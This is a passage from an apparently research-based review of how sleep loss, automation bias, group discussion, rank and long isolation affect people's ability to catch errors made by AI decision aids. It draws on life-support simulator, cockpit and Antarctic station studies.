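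Training may explain the difference from the Berlin study. Clegg's participants had about an hour to learn the simulator, while the Berlin students had four hours and a test. An astronaut who opens every reading still has to recognize the signs of a faulty flow sensor. If training is the explanation, fatigue is less of a threat to a crew that knows its life-support system well than to one that has relied on the AI to diagnose faults for half a year.

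In both experiments an alarm sounded for every fault, so they tested commission errors but provided little evidence about omission errors. Clegg and colleagues' other task comes closer to testing for omissions. Forty-seven people steered a marker, managed fuel, answered radio calls and watched for changes in lights and gauges. When the steering was difficult, they noticed 85% of red lights at 5 p.m. and 64% at 5 a.m., but nothing else they did got detectably worse.

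So a tired overseer may still be good at questioning a diagnosis but fail to notice when the AI should have given one and hasn't. In the scrubber case the AI gave a diagnosis, so the crew at least had something to check. If it had mistaken the rising carbon dioxide for sensor noise and reported nothing, the crew would have depended on someone happening to look at a gauge, and sleepiness affected performance on that sort of task.

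### Relying less is not the same as checking better

Long, dull work can also make people use an aid less without making them better overseers. In a Florida experiment, 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. In the harder of two image tasks, they had to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones that looked nearly the same. An aid gave them recommendations that were right either 60% or 87% of the time.

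As the session went on, the students followed the aid's advice on tanks less often, especially if they had the worse aid. At first they accepted its advice more often than its accuracy warranted, and by the end less often. Their own accuracy fell during the second hour, then recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see on the map that the drones had nearly finished their routes. The researchers suggest that judging the aid's advice had become an extra task, which tired students stopped doing.

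Some of that decline in reliance may have been learning, since people who discover that an aid is wrong four times in ten ought to rely on it less, tired or not. But learning doesn't explain why they ended up relying on it too little or why their answers got worse. Someone who looks only at how often a crew rejects the AI's advice could mistake this pattern for healthy scepticism.

Two experiments with military personnel give some idea of whether trained people respond differently. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 US Army drone operators in the evening, mostly after a duty day of more than 12 hours. Half had a target-finding aid that was 90% accurate, and the rest had one that was 70% accurate. The groups did not differ in trust on two standard questionnaires. But when the researchers sorted the operators by how tired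 they said they were, the gap in trust between the two aids was 5.0 points among the most tired and 0.4 among the least tired.

Taken at face value, this result means that fatigue sharpened what Lee and See call the resolution of trust. Wilson and colleagues connect it to the Berlin and Florida experiments, in which tired people also seemed more sensitive to an aid's faults. But it is a hint at most, because the 22 operators were split across two aids and three levels of fatigue, an average of fewer than four per combination, and the experiment did not produce the overall difference in trust it was designed to create.

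Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept 36 active-duty personnel awake for more than 24 hours. The participants searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats, using software that circled possible targets and was sometimes wrong. They found 79% of the main targets when rested and 78% at the end, and they accepted the software's false alarms no more often than before.

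Participants' confidence matched their accuracy less well when they were tired. The average score fell from 0.75 to 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 means that a person's confidence is unrelated to whether a call is right, and 1 means that it perfectly separates right calls from wrong ones. Trust in the software also fell, but the tired sessions always came last, so this may have been a reaction to hours of false alarms rather than to tiredness.

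A drop of 0.05 is small, but it matters to a crew because colleagues treat each other's confidence as evidence. When one of four astronauts says they are fairly sure that a sensor is at fault, the other three have to decide how much weight to give that opinion, and it deserves slightly less after a sleepless night. The same applies when a colleague is fairly sure that the AI is right.

### Evidence that sleep loss does harm oversight

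Other evidence is less reassuring. A study by the Fatigue Countermeasures Lab at NASA's Ames Research Center suggests that passively supervising a partly automated car can itself make people sleepier, especially when they are already short of sleep. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes a laboratory experiment at Washington State University in which sleep loss made it harder to adapt to the unexpected. Sleepy people may not be more cautious either. Safety+Health's *Pulling an all-nighter can lead to unsafe decisions* reports that 56 people in a sleep-deprivation experiment had weaker negative emotions about losses after 24 hours awake, and the researchers warned of riskier choices. However, the Berlin researchers had cited earlier studies in which sleep loss reduced risk-taking.

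These findings need not contradict the Berlin result. The Berlin students had a new fault about every seven minutes and a fixed list of readings that were enough to diagnose each one, while the drivers had little to do except watch. A sleepy person may follow a checking routine quite well but still struggle to stay alert between alarms or to notice that the routine no longer fits the problem. An isolated crew needs all three abilities, and the laboratory evidence is most encouraging about the ability to follow a routine.

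### Weeks of short nights

One sleepless night is also a poor model of a long mission, where the more likely problem is months of sleeping somewhat too little. Banks, Jones and colleagues (2023) state that impairment from chronic short sleep accumulates, and that researchers do not fully understand how it builds up and clears. None of the experiments with automated aids described above kept anyone short of sleep for more than one night.

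There are reasons to expect people to compensate less after the fiftieth short night than after the first. The Berlin students knew that they were impaired, rating their sleepiness at 4.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.4 during the day. They also knew that they could go to bed at 8 a.m., so they only had to keep up the extra effort until then. A crew member in the third month of bad sleep may no longer feel unusually tired, and so has less reason to double-check. Even one who does feel tired can't make an exceptional effort every day. This is an inference from how compensation seems to work, and a long enough experiment could prove it wrong.

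Poor sleep may also do harm earlier, while people are learning the system. In *Strategy development pilot study*, by Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues, people who first learned to supervise satellites while rested seemed better able to use extra cues on the display, perhaps because they had formed a better mental model of the task. The study was only a pilot, but a crew that receives a major update to its AI in midwinter would have to learn the new system while short of sleep, and might carry the resulting misunderstandings for the rest of the stay.

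### What a first failure does

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues is the most direct laboratory test of how experience with an aid affects oversight. Eighty-eight students, in four groups of 22, used the more automated version of the life-support aid. Two of the groups saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start. All four then saw it give either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. The table gives the number in each group who followed that final wrong diagnosis.

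| Had the aid failed at the start? | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing the aid fail early seems to have made students less likely to follow its later wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 who had seen a failure, 2 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. All of them had been warned that the aid could be wrong, so the experience protected them in a way the warning had not. This agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's doubts about relying on instructions.

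In the other comparison, among students who had not seen the aid fail, fewer made the error after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5. This does not support the idea that people grow steadily more careless with every success. However, there were so few errors that the difference could easily be chance, and the experiment could also have missed a moderate increase in errors after more successes.

Trust, by contrast, did rise with success. Students who had seen no failure reported more trust in each of the first three half-hour blocks, and much less as soon as the aid failed. In the group that saw a failure at the start, it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for that error. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people may react strongly to failures because they expect automation to be flawless. The beta trust model allows for this imbalance by giving failures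 more weight than successes.

Students who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed, against 92% for the others, and this gap did not close as their trust recovered. A questionnaire might therefore show trust rising in a crew that checks as carefully as ever. Other people might say that they distrust the system even though they have stopped looking at the data.

The rise in trust may not have been trust drift. The aid had been right every time, and the students could see this because a correct repair cleared the alarm within about a minute. It was reasonable for them to trust it more. The more worrying kind of drift, in which trust grows because errors go unnoticed, could hardly occur in this simulator, because a wrong repair left a red light on the screen.

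### Looking without seeing

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had first opened every reading they needed to detect the error. Students who caught the error slowed down and studied the readings that didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer on them than usual.

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided and asked what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the wrong advice, 6 had skipped some of the readings. The other 5 had opened them all, but 4 of these could not report them correctly. Three of those 4 remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although the flow on the screen had been much lower. Only one student had taken in the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway. Of the 77 who caught the error, 4 had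 gaps in what they could recall.

When people in this experiment failed, it was usually because they did not look at the relevant data or did not take in what they were looking at. Only one case in 88 involved someone seeing that the machine was wrong and deferring to it. These numbers are small, but they give a crew more reason to worry about the first kind of failure than the second. A rule that someone must open the relevant data before accepting the AI's advice would not have helped the students who looked at the data without taking it in. For the same reason, the 97% and 92% in the Berlin sleep experiment measure how many readings students opened, not how many they understood.

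It also matters which checks people drop. In the first experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not strictly necessary, but kept opening about 93% of the necessary ones. That is sensible when there are nine possible faults and everyone has learned the signs of each. On an old station with a fault nobody has seen before, the first clue might be in a reading people no longer open.

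The students were also less thorough when checking was harder. They completed 98% of the checks for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex, which required them to change a setting and see how the system responded. Users of the most automated aid were the most likely to skip this test. They never had to operate the system during a repair, and seem to have stopped operating it during diagnosis as well. The crew with the scrubbers might need to do this kind of test to find out whether a flow sensor is faulty.

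*Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation* reports that people were slower to reject an AI partner's advice than to accept it, especially when the partner was highly reliable, and slowest when they were motivated and under high stress. The extra time probably reflects more careful thought, but in an emergency it leaves the crew less time to act.

### Estimating trust without asking

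If trust changes over months, a crew or its designers might want to track it without questionnaires. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, tried to estimate it from people's physiological signals and behaviour. Twelve people worked with a simulated system that classified satellite data as showing troop movements or not. Each person used a different version of the system on each of four days. Two versions were right 67% of the time and two were right 84% of the time. At each accuracy level, one version used terse language and the other used more natural language.

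Every 45 seconds the task paused and the participant moved a slider to show how much they trusted the system. This produced 2,304 ratings. Meanwhile, sensors recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, and electrical activity and blood oxygen in the brain, and the software logged the participant's clicks. The researchers derived 680 measurements from these data and from questionnaire answers about each participant, then fitted a linear model that kept about 320 of them on average.

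On trials left out of the fitting, the model accounted for about 64% of the variation in trust ratings. Its typical error was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it predicted many of the rises and falls within a session. But the omitted trials came from the same people, on the same days, as the trials used to build it. The version fitted to all the data kept 14 predictors drawn from participants' backgrounds, such as personality and experience. With only 12 participants, those predictors could nearly identify each person, and so reflect who generally trusts more. Rindfuss and colleagues say the next step is to test the model on new people.

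A model's failure on people it was not fitted to would matter less for an isolated crew than for most users, since engineers could fit a model to each astronaut before launch. The harder problem is that the experiment could not show how trust in one system develops over months, because each participant spent 36 minutes on the task with each version of the system and believed each version to be a different system. The same heart rate might go with high trust in week one and boredom in week thirty. Even with a perfect estimate of trust, nobody could judge whether that trust was calibrated without also knowing how often the system was wrong.

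### From an afternoon to a winter

Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation is time, since effects that take months or years to develop at work had to develop in a couple of hours. They think their experiments may understate how much manual skill people lose. In the Berlin sleep experiment, students had used the aid for four hours when it first failed, compared with about 6,500 hours in a nine-month winter.

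The gap is much smaller when counted in diagnoses. A three-year Mars mission is expected to have about five urgent failures, and 22 students had seen the aid diagnose five faults correctly before it gave a wrong diagnosis. Six of them followed the wrong diagnosis. But an astronaut would see those failures months apart, among thousands of routine recommendations that nobody had reason to examine. A laboratory experiment lasting one afternoon can't show whether trust grows with the number of tests an AI passes or just with the time people spend living with it.

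Better training does not necessarily prevent complacency, since experts grow complacent too. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, and real equipment can be far more reliable than anything a laboratory can imitate. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* says that people who operate systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to trust them too much. A student who is in an experiment about mistakes and has heard that the aid makes them probably expects one sooner than an astronaut does.

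Other differences favour the crew. The students had known the simulator for a few days and had little at stake, whereas an astronaut may have serviced the scrubber and depends on it for breathable air. The aid in most of these experiments gave a one-line diagnosis. A current AI system could also explain its reasoning and answer questions, which might expose a bad inference or make it more persuasive.

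The error rates are therefore the findings least likely to apply in other settings. Even among rested students who used the same simulator and had never seen the aid fail, the share who followed its first wrong diagnosis ranged from 14% to 50% between groups. The ways people failed are more likely to carry over, because they depend on how a person handles a single check, which takes about as long on a spacecraft as it did in these experiments. A crew member can open the right reading, see the number they expected, and confirm the repair within half a minute, and in the experiments nobody else was in the room to read the number again.

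## Experiments on groups and rank: does a second person help?

Experiments suggest that having a second person reread the number helps less than one might expect. Pairs of students missed about as many of an aid's failures as students working alone, and online groups followed an AI's wrong advice more often than individuals did. A small study of teams solving puzzles found the reverse, perhaps because team members could prove to each other that the AI was wrong.

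*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment on how an automated aid affects one person's vigilance. Eighty students each flew a simplified aircraft simulation. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

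Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 2.44. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. They still did better overall, with about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. But that total weights every event equally, and a crew could lose more from one missed leak than it gains from 11 routine readings.

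On average, the students guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid doesn't explain why they obeyed it. Those who guessed lower did make fewer errors, but so did those who felt that monitoring was still their job. The more strongly students agreed that the aid had let them offload responsibility, the more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and commission errors (0.66) they made.

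### Two operators, one set of errors

Skitka's next experiment used a shorter version of the same task, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" shared responsibility for monitoring but also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Everyone had the aid, which again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

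Across all conditions, participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and having a second person made no significant difference to either. If one person misses 1.85 of six events, or 31%, two people watching independently should both miss only about 10%, or 0.6 events. The experiment would very probably have detected an improvement that large, since the spread of scores implies that a difference of about 0.7 errors would have been significant. It could easily have failed to detect a smaller benefit, such as preventing one in five omission errors. In the journal version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick describe teams and solo performers as "equally likely" to make either kind of error, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

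Only the pilots pressed buttons, so the results can't show why the second person didn't help more. Some co-pilots may have been too busy with arithmetic to notice anything, while others may have noticed and said nothing, or spoken too late. A gauge stayed in its red zone for only ten seconds, which left little time for discussion. A second person with no other job might have done better, but in the replayed cooling failure on the space station, all four crew members already had other tasks.

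Social loafing is another possible explanation. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which people cross-checked automation alone or with a partner. In a related experiment, people who knew that a crewmate was checking the same automation checked it significantly less often than people working alone. The partners' combined total did not differ significantly from one person's.

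Loafing may be worse on a real station than in a laboratory, because a winter-over crew works many long, routine shifts with little feedback and no experimenter watching. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, one of the researchers behind an experiment on people and robots says motivation tends to fall much further on such shifts. The team also points out that laboratory participants know they are being watched.

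In a parallel NASA study, two-person crews of professional pilots also showed automation bias, so expertise and a colleague together don't eliminate it. The researchers did not test pilots working alone, so the study doesn't show whether having a colleague reduces the bias.

Feeling accountable may prevent more errors than being formally held accountable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Holding pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. This doesn't prove that the feeling caused the checking, since careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. Pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, much as some students in the life-support simulator remembered a normal nitrogen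 flow. If two crew members both expect a normal reading, asking the second what the gauge said may not expose the first one's mistake.

### Telling people to check, and telling them why

In the same crew experiment, Skitka compared three ways of instructing participants. The group told that they could check the aid against the gauges and map made 3.84 commission errors on average. The group told that they must check every instruction from the aid made 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. The third group, who were also taught about automation bias, including the two kinds of error it causes and how to avoid them, made 2.59. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions, which had no detectable effect.

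Explaining the bias therefore cut commission errors by about a third, while an order and a reminder did little. Training can reduce one effect of automation bias, even if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that it does not prevent the bias. The trained students still followed more than two wrong instructions out of six, and the training did nothing for omission errors. This makes sense because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, but when the aid is silent, nothing reminds them of their training.

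The students took the test in the same session as the training, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. A crew would need the benefit to last through months in which nearly every check confirms that the AI was right.

### Groups that argue and then follow the machine

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues recruited 326 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction by COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that several US states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone. The others formed 92 groups of two or three and discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed. Everyone had first done practice cases with feedback, and the program was right on about 62% of those.

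| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI overall | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Made the correct final decision | 55% | 58% |

The difference in accuracy was not significant. Groups accepted more of the program's correct predictions, but also more of its wrong ones. Because the program was right in only about 57% of the test cases, the resulting gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out.

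They would not cancel out with a more reliable AI. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people responded to its advice in the same way, groups would reach the correct decision in about 74% of cases and individuals in 62%. Groups would look like better overseers by that measure, but they would reject only 32% of the AI's errors, compared with 47% for individuals. People would probably treat a more reliable system differently, so these figures are not forecasts. But they show why overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight when one accepted error can kill the crew.

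The chat logs suggest some reasons why groups deferred to the program. Many discussions began with its prediction, and some members reminded the others of it later. When people disagreed and nobody felt strongly, they sometimes used the prediction to break the tie. In one group, a participant leaned towards predicting a new offence, another disagreed, and a third wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

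It is reasonable to use an AI to break a tie unless the group is split over whether the AI is right. In that case, as with the scrubber, the AI's opinion is counted twice. If a crew is split two against two, going with the AI means siding with the pair who already agreed with it, even though it might feel like a fair compromise.

Groups had one advantage over individuals: their members were more confident when they rejected a wrong prediction (4.09 versus 3.81 on a five-point scale). Of four such comparisons, only this one was significant, and only narrowly. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups overturn the AI when one member has a strong and specific objection. In one chat, a participant pointed out that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, which immediately persuaded the others. The fourth astronaut, who serviced both scrubbers last week, has an objection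 of that kind.

Group members also gave the program more of the credit for correct decisions than individuals did, but no more of the blame for wrong ones. If credit and blame affect trust, a group's trust could grow faster than an individual's after successes without falling faster after failures. That would encourage trust drift, although Chiang and colleagues did not follow anyone long enough to test this.

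In an exploratory analysis, Chiang and colleagues classed 13 of the groups as cognitively diverse, meaning that every two members had given different weight to a defendant's race or the seriousness of the charge in an earlier task. These groups followed the program 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups, but they were no more accurate. The researchers warn against reading much into this. Pairs could also meet the definition more easily than groups of three, so group size may explain some of the result. Even if diversity explains the difference, mission planners have little reason to expect a diverse crew to be better at rejecting wrong recommendations.

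The participants also knew very little about the task. In a pilot study, people who made the same predictions without the program were right only 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Relying on the program made sense for them, but it would make less sense for engineers who know their own equipment.

### When someone can prove the AI wrong

Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found less automation bias in groups than in individuals. Forty-six master's students solved 19 logic puzzles with help from a simulated chatbot. The researchers wrote the chatbot's answers in advance, 13 right and six wrong, and put nine of the right ones first to build trust. The students first answered each puzzle privately. Twenty-two then saw the chatbot's answer and made a final choice alone. The others worked in teams of four, some of which discussed the puzzle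 before seeing the chatbot's answer and some only afterwards.

The chatbot was right 68% of the time, and students working alone with it were right 69% of the time. Teams that talked first reached 75%, and teams that saw its answer first reached 79%. The teams' advantage over the chatbot was not statistically significant. But teams were significantly less likely than individuals to abandon a correct answer for the chatbot's wrong one, which was the study's measure of automation bias.

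The type of task may explain why this result differs from Chiang and colleagues'. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can usually show the others why the answer is right, but nobody in the chatroom could prove that a defendant would not reoffend. The students had also committed to an answer privately, while the chatroom groups saw the AI's prediction from the start. The astronauts' dispute would resemble the puzzle if they could test the flow sensor in a few minutes. If they couldn't, it would be more like the chatroom, with four people exchanging hunches while the AI offered a definite answer.

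Teams that talked before considering the chatbot's advice showed less automation bias, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. Natali and colleagues suspect that these teams had already settled on an answer and then discounted the chatbot. They also had only one minute to consider the advice, while the other teams had two, so it is unclear whether the order or the time made the difference.

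Among the teams that talked first, combining the members' private answers would have produced 38 errors. Discussion cut these to 32, and seeing the chatbot's answers cut them to 19. These results fit poorly with Natali and colleagues' conclusion that discussion with peers is the most powerful aid to performance. They also report only six teams, although their error counts imply seven.

### An AI with a vote

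Some designers may want an AI to take part in the discussion. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) set up ten panels, each with two English teachers and an AI, to rank three student essays. A trained model produced the AI's scores, and a hidden researcher decided when it spoke, using a limited set of prepared questions and answers. The members ranked the essays silently, presented their rankings, discussed them by video call and then cast one vote each.

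The teachers treated the AI as a lesser member despite its equal vote. It couldn't follow the discussion or respond properly to their arguments, and 11 of the 20 teachers preferred to think of it as an assistant. Five strongly opposed giving it a vote at all. Even so, nine of the ten panels ended with the ranking the AI had proposed at the start.

The voting rule explains most of that result. In seven panels, one of the teachers had agreed with the AI from the beginning, and judging by the figures, both had in another panel. The AI's ranking therefore had a majority in eight panels before anyone spoke. The seven teachers who initially disagreed with both a colleague and the AI provide better evidence of influence. Five of them adopted the majority's ranking, and the other two moved towards it.

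These teachers often said that their colleague had persuaded them and the AI had not. But one recalled that she still disagreed after hearing her colleague, and began to doubt herself only when she saw that the AI's ranking matched her colleague's exactly. Every panel included an AI, so nobody can tell how many teachers would have given way to the colleague alone. There was also no correct ranking to show whether they were right to give way.

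Giving way can be sensible when two judges have independently reached the same answer. Here they had, because everyone ranked the essays in silence first. In the scrubber case, the AI announces its diagnosis and then three people agree with it. The fourth astronaut may feel outnumbered four to one, even though the other three have only repeated the AI's opinion. If each had written down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, their agreement would be much stronger evidence that the diagnosis was right.

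A current language model could follow the teachers' conversation and answer their objections, so it would probably seem more like a full member of the group. It might then help a lone dissenter by taking an objection seriously, or it might do more to wear that person down.

### Does a leader's trust spread?

None of these experiments directly tests whether a leader's trust in an AI spreads to the rest of a team. In the drone experiment by Guo and colleagues, partners influenced each other's trust, but they were equals and had to exchange ratings. A direct test would give a leader unearned confidence in the AI and then measure whether junior members stopped checking it.

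In interviews, one teacher said that the views of experienced senior teachers probably carried more than 90% of the weight in a group's final decision. Another described following senior colleagues' grading decisions while privately disagreeing, then adding her own thoughts when she gave students their results. If crews behave like this, members may publicly agree with a commander who is confident in the AI without changing their own beliefs. McCauley's distinction between compliance and persuasion suggests that a private vote could then reveal their doubts.

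One teacher also said talking with the AI kept attention on the essay, whereas she might not argue with a powerful or very experienced colleague. Several others liked that the AI would question people regardless of their status. An AI might therefore help a junior crew member who disagrees with the commander, if it supports the junior's view. But when the commander has accepted the AI's advice and the junior thinks it is wrong, the junior faces opposition from both.

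### Giving the AI a rank

An Australian experiment suggests that presenting the AI as the most junior member of the crew, a possible remedy if juniors defer to seniors, could backfire. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people guided aircraft past a danger zone in a simple air-traffic game. An artificial teammate suggested routes, which the player could accept, reject or ignore. Every player had a two-star rank. The teammate's picture showed one, two or three stars, but its error rates were the same at every rank.

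Players' odds of accepting a suggestion were 1.56 times as high when it came from a one-star teammate as from a three-star one. When the teammate looked human, players also blamed the three-star version more for poor results, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. Gall and Stanton suggest that Australians may be less receptive to orders from above, since their players scored low on a measure of power distance. People in a more deferential culture might respond the opposite way.

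If the same thing happened in a crew, calling the AI an assistant might lead people to accept more of its advice. It might also make them feel more responsible for the outcome, which could encourage checking. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger, because players who accept more suggestions are not necessarily worse at spotting the bad ones.

The finding about rank is weak. When the researchers asked players whether each teammate had been a leader or a follower, the answers did not differ detectably by rank, and Gall and Stanton urge caution for that reason. The main analysis also appears to treat about 8,200 decisions by 31 people as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is. The researchers counted taking manual control as a lack of trust, although some players may have enjoyed steering.

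A person's role in the team may matter, as well as the AI's rank. Spenceley and Mehta (2026), in *When robots reshape teams*, recorded brain activity in pairs of people searching a virtual building for disaster victims. One person was the mission commander, who was heavily involved in the search, and the other was the safety officer, who was less involved. Each pair worked with a navigator, either a researcher posing as another participant or a robot that a researcher secretly controlled. When the navigator was a robot, brain measures linked to social thinking worsened in the commanders but not in the safety officers. Reported workload stayed stable, and trust within the teams was similar with either navigator.

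That is a reason not to assume that an AI affects every crew member the same way, or that a questionnaire will reveal the effect. The less involved person might be better placed to notice trouble. The researchers measured brain activity, trust and the number of victims found, but did not test whether a safety officer would overrule the robot or challenge a commander who relied on it.

### Captains and first officers

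Airline cockpit research comes closer to the problem of a junior who has to step in. *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* (Fabre, 2018) describes a 1970s simulator experiment in which captains pretended to pass out during landing. Almost a quarter of the first officers did not take control.

Fear of contradicting the captain can't easily explain this, because the captain appeared to be unconscious. Fabre suggests that first officers can feel less engaged, less responsible or less entitled to act than captains. A crew member could similarly notice that the AI has failed, meet no opposition, and still wait for someone else to switch it off. Fabre thinks a new study would probably find a better result, because airlines have since changed how cockpits work. An isolated crew that has never practised stopping its AI may not have made a similar change.

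Fabre describes two crashes in which rank prevented an override at different steps. On Korean Air cargo flight 8509, the first officer noticed a catastrophic error by a domineering captain but said nothing for fear of reprisal. On First Air flight 6560, in 2011, the first officer noticed the aircraft was off course and warned the captain repeatedly. The captain, who had much more experience of Arctic flying, thought the nearby magnetic pole was disturbing the instruments. Training juniors to speak up might have helped the Korean Air crew, but on the First Air flight it was the captain who needed to learn to listen to warnings.

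The First Air captain also dismissed instruments that were right. Seniority can lead someone to reject good information from a machine as well as accept bad information. If the fourth astronaut were the commander and the AI's diagnosis were correct, the same confidence in their own experience could kill the crew.

Fabre does not recommend abolishing rank. A clear hierarchy seems to have helped crews in emergencies such as the 2009 landing on the Hudson River. When an Air France flight from Rio to Paris crashed the same year, two first officers were at the controls. These are individual cases, and a good captain may have mattered more than the hierarchy on the Hudson. Fabre prefers better training about hierarchy, and procedures that help first officers be assertive. Airlines already had a teamwork programme called crew resource management. According to Shively, Lachter and colleagues, the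 industry developed it after accidents in which the crew was at fault, and one of its aims is to make sure that pilots draw on their teammates' opinions.

### What a junior would have to do

None of these experiments tested whether a junior member would stop an AI that a senior colleague had endorsed. Chiang and colleagues measured reliance by how often a group's final answer matched the AI's, which does not distinguish a member who objected and then gave way from one who never doubted it. Blame and stated trust are even weaker evidence of how people would act. A crew member who distrusts the AI and is ready to blame it may still leave it running because the commander wants it on.

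What happens when nobody acts also matters. The chatroom groups could not move on until everyone had chosen the same prediction, so one hesitant member could hold up the decision. But an AI that acts by itself carries on while people hesitate. A better experiment would use an AI that proceeds unless someone stops it, a senior who has publicly approved its plan, and a junior with good evidence that the plan is wrong. It would record separately whether the junior noticed the problem, spoke up, persuaded the senior and pressed the stop button.

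### Strangers and shipmates

Most of these participants also lacked the shared history that an isolated crew has. Chiang and colleagues' participants were anonymous, saw each other only as animal avatars and worked together once. Spenceley and Mehta made sure their participants had never met, then gave them five to ten minutes to introduce themselves and plan an imaginary picnic. Chiang and colleagues warn against applying their results to groups whose members know each other, work together for a long time or have real expertise.

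Shared history could help a dissenter. A crew knows who serviced the scrubbers, who understands sensors and who tends to sound too certain. Strangers in a chatroom can't weigh each other's opinions that way, which may be one reason they turned to the machine. A crew that has argued and made up many times may also find it easier to argue again.

But a crew also remembers who was wrong last time. If someone raises two false alarms about the AI in the second month, the others may not listen in the seventh, even if the evidence is better. The people in the chatroom could disagree with almost no social consequences, since they would never knowingly meet again, yet some of them still let the machine decide rather than continue the argument. A crew that lives together has more reason to do the same.

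## Polar stations: what a winter in isolation does to a crew

People who winter together in Antarctica build up the shared history that laboratory participants lack. At several stations they also slept badly, grew lonelier or quarrelled more over the months. Most kept working well, and 16 people who ran a simulated life-support system through an Antarctic winter showed no general decline. But researchers have hardly ever tested how winterers handle an automated system's errors, so most of the evidence is about the crews' condition rather than their ability to oversee such a system.

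### Twelve people at Concordia

Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026), in *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, followed 12 people through ten months at Concordia. In months 1, 3, 6 and 9, the crew wore chest sensors for two weeks and then answered questionnaires about that period. The sensors exchanged weak radio signals and logged a contact whenever two people faced each other within about a metre and a half. Two crew members left for medical reasons after the first round, and two newcomers replaced them.

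Loneliness and conflict rose over the winter, while cohesion and people's ratings of their own performance fell. The estimated trends appear to be changes per survey. If so, loneliness rose by 2.4 points from one survey to the next, on a scale from 20 to 80. On five-point scales, conflict rose by 0.35 points per survey, cohesion fell by 0.42 and self-rated performance fell by 0.24. Cohesion would then have dropped by more than a point between the first survey and the last.

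The crew also answered questions about suspicion. Their average score for believing that crewmates were watching or gossiping about them rose from 18.5 in month 3 to 22.4 in month 6, on a scale from 16 to 80. That was still near the bottom of the scale, but the scores had spread out. One person had scores that count as severe, above 40 on both this scale and a similar one for believing that others meant them harm.

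The evidence for growing suspicion is weaker than for the other changes. The main test showed no significant change across the four surveys. Cantisani and colleagues compared months 3 and 6 only after noticing a jump in the data, and their p-value of 0.03 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.06. A second model, which used all the available answers, did show an upward trend on both suspicion scales.

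Even mild suspicion could affect how a crew handles doubts about an AI. Someone who thinks the others are gossiping may hear a question about the AI's diagnosis as a criticism of whoever accepted it. They might also come to trust the AI more than a colleague. Nobody tested either possibility at Concordia.

Cantisani and colleagues acknowledge that their single crew is a sample of one for studying how groups behave. But *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance* (Sletten, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022) followed 51 winterers at three Australian stations for about six months, and cohesion and conflict each changed in the same direction as in the single crew. The table gives the share of respondents who reported each condition.

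| | April | September |
|---|---|---|
| At least moderate cohesion | 96% | 58% |
| At least moderate personal conflict | 30% | 73% |
| At least moderate conflict over ways of working | 11% | 54% |

Only 27 people answered in April, compared with 36 or 37 in September, so a change in who replied may explain part of the difference. A dispute about an AI's diagnosis would probably look most like conflict over ways of working. More conflict of this kind isn't necessarily bad for oversight, since people who argue about how to do a job are still voicing objections.

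### Contact, cliques and standing

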